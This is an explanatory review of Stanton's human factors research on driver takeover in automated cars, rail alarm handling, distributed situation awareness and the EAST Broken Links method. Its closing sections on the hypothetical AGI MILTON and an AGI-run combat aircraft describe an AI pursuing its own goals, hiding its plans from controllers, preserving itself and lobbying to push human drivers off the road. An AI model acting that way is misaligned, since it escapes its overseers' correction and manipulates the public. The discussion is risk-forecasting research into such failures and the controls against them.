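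Eriksson has quoted the United Nations rule for automated lane keeping, which requires the car to wait at least ten seconds after asking the driver to take over before it starts a manoeuvre to minimise the risk. Ten seconds is more than twice the median time for the drivers who were only watching, but less than half the longest time, so the slowest drivers rely on the manoeuvre for protection. Warnings on real cars can be far shorter. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* (2025) describes vehicle tests in which two cars alerted the driver only about half a second before they left their lane.

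It is less clear how well simulator times carry over to the road. Eriksson compared the simulator group with a group who drove a Tesla Model S, found that their times correlated strongly, and concluded that the simulator was a valid research tool. But the groups contained different people, so he presumably matched the times by rank. Any two lists sorted from shortest to longest tend to correlate strongly, even if the times in one are much longer than in the other.

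Liang and colleagues warn that takeover times in real cars can differ substantially from those in simulators. They calculated an average of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers that four manufacturers recorded, compared with 2.72 seconds in the wider research literature. The manufacturers' drivers were probably trained test staff, so ordinary owners may not be that fast.

### A Tesla on public roads

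The Tesla trial also gave Stanton's group video of how people behave with a Level 2 system in traffic. Twelve drivers with experience of driver assistance each spent about 40 minutes on roads and motorways in Warwickshire, with Autopilot available and a safety driver beside them. Banks, Eriksson and colleagues analysed the recordings in *Is partially automated driving, a bad idea?* (2018).

After 60 seconds without input from the driver, the car displayed a message to hold the steering wheel. Eleven of the 12 drivers triggered the message, 20 times in all, and seven times they ignored it for another 15 seconds until a tone sounded. One driver stayed hands-free for 77 seconds and took the wheel only after the safety driver intervened.

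Banks and colleagues reported a total of 21.75 minutes of hands-free driving in about eight hours. This equals the sum of 20 periods of 60 seconds and seven of 15 seconds, so it appears to leave out every hands-free spell too short to trigger a warning, and the true total was probably higher.

Four drivers lost track of whether they or the car was in control. One of them signalled to leave the motorway to see whether Autopilot would take the exit, but nudged the wheel, which switched Autopilot off. The driver's hands kept hovering over the wheel while nobody steered. When the car did not take the exit, the driver took hold of the wheel again and said "Don't worry, I had a handle on it", still unaware of the mistake. Another driver drank coffee for about 11 seconds with no hands on the wheel.

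A road trial like this can reveal mistakes that no one thought to build into a simulator, but it cannot show how common they are among owners. There were only 12 drivers, they were using an unfamiliar car and were asked to hand over and resume control along the way, and the safety driver's presence may have made them bolder. The researchers also did not systematically compare the drivers' behaviour under Autopilot and in the manual parts of the trip, so the study cannot show whether Autopilot made them less safe overall.

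Banks and colleagues expected drivers' behaviour to worsen with longer use. A month-long American study of 20 volunteers gives this some support. Houghton (2020) reports in *Study highlights the dangers of partially autonomous cars* that as drivers grew comfortable with their cars' assistance features, they more often took their hands off the wheel or looked away at a phone or the console.

### The cliff-edge principle

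Banks and colleagues concluded that a person should either control at least one of speed and steering or leave the driving entirely to the car. Stanton had already argued in the engineering magazine *Ingenia* in 2015 that designers were giving drivers an impossible task. In *To automate or not to automate* (2023), Young and Stanton turned this view into a general rule for safety-critical work, which they call the cliff-edge principle. Under this principle, designers should hold automation back until it can do the whole task with perfect reliability, then move to full automation in one step.

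Their argument has three premises, most of them older than automated cars:

1. People are poor at watching a system for long periods when little happens.
2. Partial automation leaves them the situations the machine cannot handle, while taking away the practice they need to handle them. Lisanne Bainbridge made the first half of this argument in 1983 and James Reason the second in 1987.
3. The more reliable the automation becomes, the more people depend on it, so a system that almost never fails finds them least prepared.

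The principle rules out systems that do most of the driving and keep a human as the fallback, which covers Levels 2 and 3. It permits cars that need no driver, automation of small tasks that need little conscious thought or exceed human ability, such as stability control, and safety systems that stay in the background until an emergency. Young and Stanton would use the remaining technology to inform the driver. For example, they suggest that the sensors in adaptive cruise control could warn of a closing gap instead of controlling the speed. Their position is stricter than that of Banks and colleagues, who would allow automation of speed alone. It would also replace the kind of product whose interface Stanton helped design for Jaguar.

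The experiments show that drivers supervising automation respond late or lose track of what the car is doing, which supports the premises behind the ban more than the ban itself. Automation with a late human backup could still be safer than a person driving unaided if it prevents more crashes than its failures cause. The 1997 study tested drivers only when the system failed, so it could not count crashes the system would have prevented. Settling the matter requires comparing crash rates for similar drivers on similar roads, with and without the automation. By about 2018, on-road analyses by America's Insurance Institute for Highway Safety had found a benefit from Level 1 systems, while the evidence for higher levels was mixed.

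Young and Stanton discuss the main opposing argument, made by the design researcher Don Norman, that driving automation should be adopted early because it would cause fewer accidents than distracted people do. Kalra and Groves of the RAND Corporation modelled the effects of delaying automated cars and found that introducing cars only slightly safer than human drivers could save hundreds of thousands of lives over 15 to 30 years. Young and Stanton reply that such estimates may leave out accidents that happen when people supervise automation badly, and that warnings and better displays could bring some of the benefit without that risk.

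Their reply is reasonable for a car that needs supervision, but not for one that needs none, because that car has no supervisor who could fail. If such a car crashed half as often as people do, the demand for perfect reliability would keep it off the road, and more people would die. The principle would be easier to defend if it required cars driving without human help to be clearly safer than human drivers.

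Others in the field would rather improve supervised automation than ban it. In 2015, Kyriakidis, Stanton and colleagues interviewed 12 human factors researchers, who wanted cars to keep drivers informed of what the automation could do and whether it was on, and to make changes of control safe. Nasser also favours displays with continuous, easily understood feedback. Stanton's experience suggests that better design has limited benefits. In Leesman's *A brain as good as ours*, an interview from 2022 or later, he recalled that letting drivers customise the handover in a Jaguar Land Rover project made them happier, but takeover times did not improve "dramatically".

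### Stanton's forecast for driverless cars

In the same interview, Stanton compared supervising an automated car to the job of a driving instructor, who must watch both the road and the learner and keep deciding whether to intervene. He thought people could keep this up for about 20 minutes. He also doubted that fully driverless cars would arrive soon. He said narrow AI might be enough for motorways, but a car would need artificial general intelligence to cope with pedestrians, cyclists and stray footballs in towns. He mentioned guesses that this would take 50 to 100 years, without endorsing them, and noted that for 30 years people had been predicting automated motorway driving within the next 10 or 20.

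The claim about towns has not held up well. Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and later expanded it to San Francisco, Los Angeles and other cities. Its cars deal with pedestrians and cyclists every day without artificial general intelligence. They operate at Level 4 within mapped areas, and remote staff can advise a car that gets stuck. Stanton's caution is still reasonable for a mass-produced car that can drive anywhere.

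Waymo's service fits the cliff-edge principle in one respect, since its passengers never have to supervise the car. Customers could skip the supervised stage only because Waymo had first spent years testing its cars with trained staff ready to take over.

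## Models of accidents, teams and future AI systems

Stanton and his colleagues have used models to study fatal train crashes, which researchers cannot stage with volunteers, and machines that nobody has built yet. The models describe what each person or device has to do and what information each one needs.

### The signaller at Ladbroke Grove

On 5 October 1999, a commuter train leaving Paddington station in London passed a red signal and hit an oncoming high-speed train at a combined speed of 130 mph. The crash killed 31 people, including both drivers. Lord Cullen, who led the public inquiry, criticised the signaller for taking about 18 seconds to respond to the alarm, though he accepted that a faster response could not have prevented the crash. In *Modelling of human alarm handling response times*, Stanton and Baber (2008) asked whether 18 seconds was slow.

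The alarm was a "tweet" that sounded the same for every kind of warning, so the signaller had to search a screen to find out what it meant. Only about 1 percent of alarms needed any action. When a train did pass a red signal, it usually stopped within a safe stretch of track beyond it, and the signaller told the inquiry that he had expected this. The rule book required signallers to act immediately but did not specify which action was best.

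Stanton and Baber made two estimates of a reasonable response time. One came from 13 studies of alarms in aircraft, nuclear plants and process control. They split the response into stages and took the shortest and longest times for each.

| Stage | Shortest (seconds) | Longest (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing the alarm | 1 | 2 |
| Acknowledging it | 1 | 7 |
| Analysing it | 2 | 6 |
| Investigating the cause | 6 | 30 |
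| Correcting the problem | 7 | 45 |
| Total | 17 | 90 |

None of the studies was about railways, and only six measured the time to a corrective action. The shortest average among those six was 17.12 seconds, so the 17-second total appears to be based largely on one study. Most of the others reported times between 20 and 60 seconds.

The other estimate used critical path analysis, a technique from project management. The analyst lists every small task and works out which can overlap. A signaller can hear an alarm while looking at a display, for example, but cannot read two screens at once. The predicted time is the total for the longest chain of tasks that must be done in sequence. Using published timings, such as 0.3 seconds to hear the alarm and 2.3 seconds to search a screen, Stanton and Baber got about 19 seconds. They concluded that the signaller's response was "not just reasonable, but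 commendable".

The close match is weaker evidence than it looks, because the model includes the signaller's decisions. The signaller reads the first alarm, assumes the train will stop, and repeats the search when another alarm confirms that it has not. Without the repeated steps, the total time falls to about 15 seconds. The model therefore shows how long a response takes if the signaller waits for confirmation, but not whether waiting was right. The best defence of waiting is that nearly all earlier alarms had needed no action.

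In the litigation, Stanton gave expert evidence for Network Rail, the company responsible for Britain's track and signalling. That is a good reason to examine the model's assumptions, which the paper describes in enough detail for others to change them and repeat the calculations.

### Looking beyond the driver

Ten years after the Ladbroke Grove rail accident, Stanton and Walker still considered it an open question why the commuter train's driver had passed the red signal. In *Exploring the Psychological Factors involved in the Ladbroke Grove Rail Accident*, they combined critical path analysis with research on human error and examined five aspects of train operation, including how drivers customarily used a reminder device in the cab.

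Stanton also co-wrote analyses of two fatal crashes involving automated cars. In 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot hit a lorry crossing a Florida highway. In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was looking away from the road. He and his co-authors argued in both analyses that blaming the driver left out much of the explanation. They pointed to the Tesla's design, which made the driver supervise the car, a task people do badly, and in the Uber case they examined the wider system around the car as well as the driver.

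Similarly, an article in HindSight (2021), an air traffic safety magazine, attributes recent incidents in aviation and road transport to designers who had not fully considered what information the automation needed or had to pass to people. This fits the takeover experiments, in which drivers supervising automation responded late. But even when a design is at fault, the driver's responsibility also depends on what the driver knew and could have done.

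In *Are accident analysis methods fit for purpose?*, Hulme, Stanton and colleagues tested three methods for tracing an accident through a whole system, including AcciMap, which charts causes at every level from the front line to government. They concluded that such methods need further research before analysts can use them with confidence.

### Who knows what in a team

Much of this work is based on the idea of distributed situation awareness. Situation awareness usually means a person's grasp of what is going on. In *Distributed Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (2006), Stanton, Stewart and colleagues instead treated it as a property of a system and defined it as "activated knowledge for a specific task within a system".

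They illustrate it with a fire crew. A handheld gas analyser shows that the level of toxic gas has crossed a threshold. The firefighter carrying it reads the display and decides to leave the building. The incident commander sees the firefighter pause in the doorway, realises that something is wrong and pulls the crew back. The commander has not seen the reading, and the firefighter does not need to know the commander's plan for the whole crew.

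In this theory, a device can have situation awareness, at least in the limited sense that it holds relevant information. People and devices with different jobs need different but compatible information. Information can also pass without words, as it did in the doorway, and one member of the system can make up for what another has missed. A designer who followed the theory would therefore work out what information each person needs and when, rather than give everyone the same display.

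Mica Endsley objected to this view. Her 1995 model, the best-known account of situation awareness in individuals, has three levels: perceiving what is there, understanding what it means and projecting what will happen next. In a 2015 review, she argued that criticisms of the model rested on misunderstandings. She also objected that if awareness belongs to the system, it seems enough for the necessary knowledge to exist somewhere in it. At Ladbroke Grove, the signalling computer registered the train beyond the red signal at once, but this was no use until the signaller found and understood the message.

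Stanton's group replied in *Let the reader decide* (2015) that the distributed view was a new paradigm and that a "groundswell of studies" was shifting the evidence in its favour. The growing number of studies shows that researchers find the idea useful, but not that it predicts performance better than Endsley's model. A stronger answer is that the theory itself requires the right information to reach the right person or device in time. On that reading, Ladbroke Grove is a failure of distributed awareness too, and the two sides disagree more about where to start the analysis than about what went wrong.

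Stanton later took a more conciliatory position. *State-of-science* (Stanton, Salmon and colleagues, 2017) reviewed models of awareness in individuals, teams and systems, and concluded that no single approach suits every problem. Endsley's model is the natural choice for finding out whether one pilot has understood a display, while the distributed approach is more useful for finding out why a warning never reached the pilot.

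### How EAST maps a system

Event Analysis of Systemic Teamwork (EAST) gives analysts a way to put the theory into practice. In the 2006 paper, Stanton and colleagues applied it to simulated operations rooms for the Royal Navy's Type 23 frigates. An observer sat behind a crew member, plugged into the console to hear the radio exchanges, and noted hand gestures and written messages as well. The researchers combined these observations with hierarchical task analysis and interviews to draw three networks:

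- **The task network** links goals that depend on one another. On the frigate, the crew had to identify a target before they could assess the threat and assign a weapon.
- **The social network** links the people and devices that communicate, such as the captain, the warfare officers and the helicopter controller.
- **The information network** links the pieces of knowledge that the system needs. The 2006 paper calls it a knowledge network.

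For the fire crew, the task network would link measuring the gas to deciding whether to leave. The social network would link the analyser to the firefighter and the firefighter to the commander. The information network would include "gas level". Combining the networks shows which information has to travel along each link.

In 2017 Stanton and Catherine Harvey introduced EAST Broken Links, which uses this description to find risks. For each link in the task and social networks, the analyst supposes that one piece of information fails to pass along it and writes down what could happen. If the firefighter never learns the gas level, for example, the crew may stay in the building. The method starts from the connections between tasks, people and devices, unlike SHERPA, which starts from a list of errors a person might make at each step.

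### MILTON, an imagined AGI that runs the roads

From 2021, Stanton and his collaborators applied this approach to AGI, starting with a review of 16 articles on its risks. The articles warned that an AGI might escape human control, receive or develop unsafe goals, or lack adequate ethics, and that the worst outcomes could threaten humanity's existence. The team found little formal modelling behind these warnings and few descriptions of what an AGI would do in a particular job.

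In *Forecasting emergent risks in advanced AI systems*, McLean, King and colleagues (2023) tried to fill that gap. They imagined MILTON (Multi-functional Intelligent Learning Traffic Optimisation Network), a government-owned AGI that would manage the roads of one Australian state from about 2050. It would control automated vehicles, road signs and surveillance systems, while a team of technicians, programmers and computer scientists monitored it. Its goals would be a safe, efficient, environmentally sustainable and economically sound road system.

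The researchers designed this world in three online workshops. Six of the eight authors then built the EAST networks at a two-day meeting, and the other two, Stanton and Baber, reviewed the networks afterwards and suggested changes. The resulting networks had five main tasks, 41 kinds of information, and a total of 33 people, organisations and technologies.

One of the broken links concerns crash data. Operating the AGI requires information about crashes and injuries from the day-to-day operation of the roads. Without it, MILTON cannot respond to new kinds of crash, and road safety suffers. If MILTON does not pass the data on to vehicle manufacturers, cars may not become safer, and if the data do not reach the state government, it may miss a new pattern of crashes between automated vehicles. McLean and colleagues point out that incomplete crash data are already a problem, because police reports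 often serve legal purposes more than prevention.

The researchers identified 363 risks in this way, 141 from links between tasks and 222 from links in the social network. A risk can belong to several categories, so the category counts add up to more than 363.

| Category | Task links | Social links | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 65 | 118 | 183 |
| Efficiency | 51 | 81 | 132 |
| Public relations | 38 | 35 | 73 |
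| Design | none reported | 26 | 26 |
| Environment | 7 | 14 | 21 |
| Removal from human control | 11 | 10 | 21 |
| Economic performance | 6 | 12 | 18 |
| Compliance | 6 | 5 | 11 |
| Self-preservation | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| All risks | 141 | 222 | 363 |

Most of the risks are failures a traffic engineer would recognise, such as congestion when traffic information does not arrive. McLean and colleagues also describe a less expected risk involving public relations. They argue that if people hear too little about how MILTON is performing, they may come to distrust it and demand its removal.

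The 21 risks about human control are closer to the usual fears about AGI. In one, MILTON's objectives do not pass from its human managers to its operations, so it may pursue goals of its own. In others, its plans or the reasons for its decisions do not reach its controllers, who then cannot tell whether to intervene. Most of the published examples describe people losing track of what the AGI is doing, rather than an AGI trying to escape. The team's remedy, which follows from distributed situation awareness, is to give controllers a clear view of the information, simulations and plans the AGI is using.

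These numbers count the ways things could go wrong. They don't measure how likely or serious each one is. The 21 control risks make up about 6 percent of the total, but a single one could matter more than a hundred traffic jams. The counts also depend on how finely the researchers divided the information. If they had treated "hazards" and "incidents" as one item, they would probably have found fewer safety risks.

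McLean and colleagues also speculate about deliberate manipulation. They suggest that, because social media and personal apps were among the best-connected parts of the social network, MILTON might use them to campaign against human drivers, or lobby governments and insurers to push those drivers off the road. This idea comes from interpreting the network, not from analysing a broken link. EAST Broken Links is used to find harm caused by missing information, but in this scenario every message would arrive as intended.

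### Combat aircraft and three kinds of control

The team also imagined an uncrewed combat aircraft run by an AGI, and sorted its risks into five categories: suboptimal performance, goal alignment, superintelligence, over-control and enfeeblement. Goal alignment risks arise when the AGI's goals differ from those of the people it serves, and superintelligence risks when it far exceeds human abilities. Enfeeblement is the loss of human skills through dependence on the AGI. The team thought existing defence design processes could manage most of the performance risks, but that the other categories needed new controls.

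The team proposed controls on the developers, inside the AGI, and in the sociotechnical system around it. Some of the MILTON study's suggestions can illustrate all three. Requiring complete and varied training data is a control on developers, limiting how much priority the AGI can give any one task is a control inside the AGI, and human oversight of its reasoning is a control in the surrounding system.

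Placing controls in all three helps because one may work when another fails. If MILTON's priorities are badly set, for example, a controller who can see its plans might still stop a harmful one. But the controls are not fully independent, since the controller may rely on MILTON to report those plans accurately. The team has identified places where protection is needed, but has not shown that any particular control would work on a system more capable than its supervisors.

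### How far to trust the forecasts

No one can yet compare the 363 risks identified for MILTON with what happens on a road system run by an AGI. The researchers chose the scenario, goals and networks, so the risks they found depend on what they included. They left out cyberattacks, for instance, and links between parties other than MILTON. The date of 2050 came from expert forecasts published in 2011 and 2016, before the rapid progress of large language models, so it is better treated as part of the scenario than as a prediction.

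One analyst then broke the links, another reviewed the results, and the rest of the team settled disagreements by discussion. Nobody outside the team checked the networks or the risks. McLean and colleagues acknowledge this, but note that they have experience in road safety and that members of the team developed the method. Their experience may make the analysis better informed, but it does not show whether another team would reach the same results. Because the team settled disagreements by discussion, readers also cannot tell how much the analysts would have differed if they had worked separately.

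In tests on other systems, Hulme, Stanton and colleagues (2022) found only weak to moderate reliability and validity for EAST Broken Links, Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) and the Networked Hazard Analysis and Risk Management System (Net-HARMS). Participants applied the methods on two occasions, and the researchers compared the results with each other and with a reference standard. STPA identified the most risks.

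*Using systems thinking-based risk assessment methods to assess hazardous manual tasks*, by McCormack, Read and Hulme, compared four methods, including EAST Broken Links, on a hypothetical workplace. STPA did best overall, with the highest hit rate, the second-lowest false alarm rate and the highest Matthews correlation coefficient (the same statistic as the phi coefficient in the radio-cassette study). But only one analyst used each method, so the ranking may partly reflect the analysts' skill.

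Using more analysts might help. *Network hazard Analysis and Risk Management Systems risk assessment validation* reports that individuals using Net-HARMS performed poorly against an expert analysis, but pooling their results significantly improved validity. If the same is true of EAST Broken Links, several people should have broken MILTON's links separately and then pooled their results. Pooling would not correct a mistake in the networks themselves, because every analyst would start from the same networks.

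The Net-HARMS comparison also measured agreement with experts rather than with later accidents. A harder test would be to apply EAST Broken Links to an automated system about to enter service, such as a driverless taxi fleet in a new city, and compare the predicted risks with incident reports a few years later. Until someone does this, designers can use the MILTON list to check who must receive which information, but not to estimate how dangerous such a system would be.
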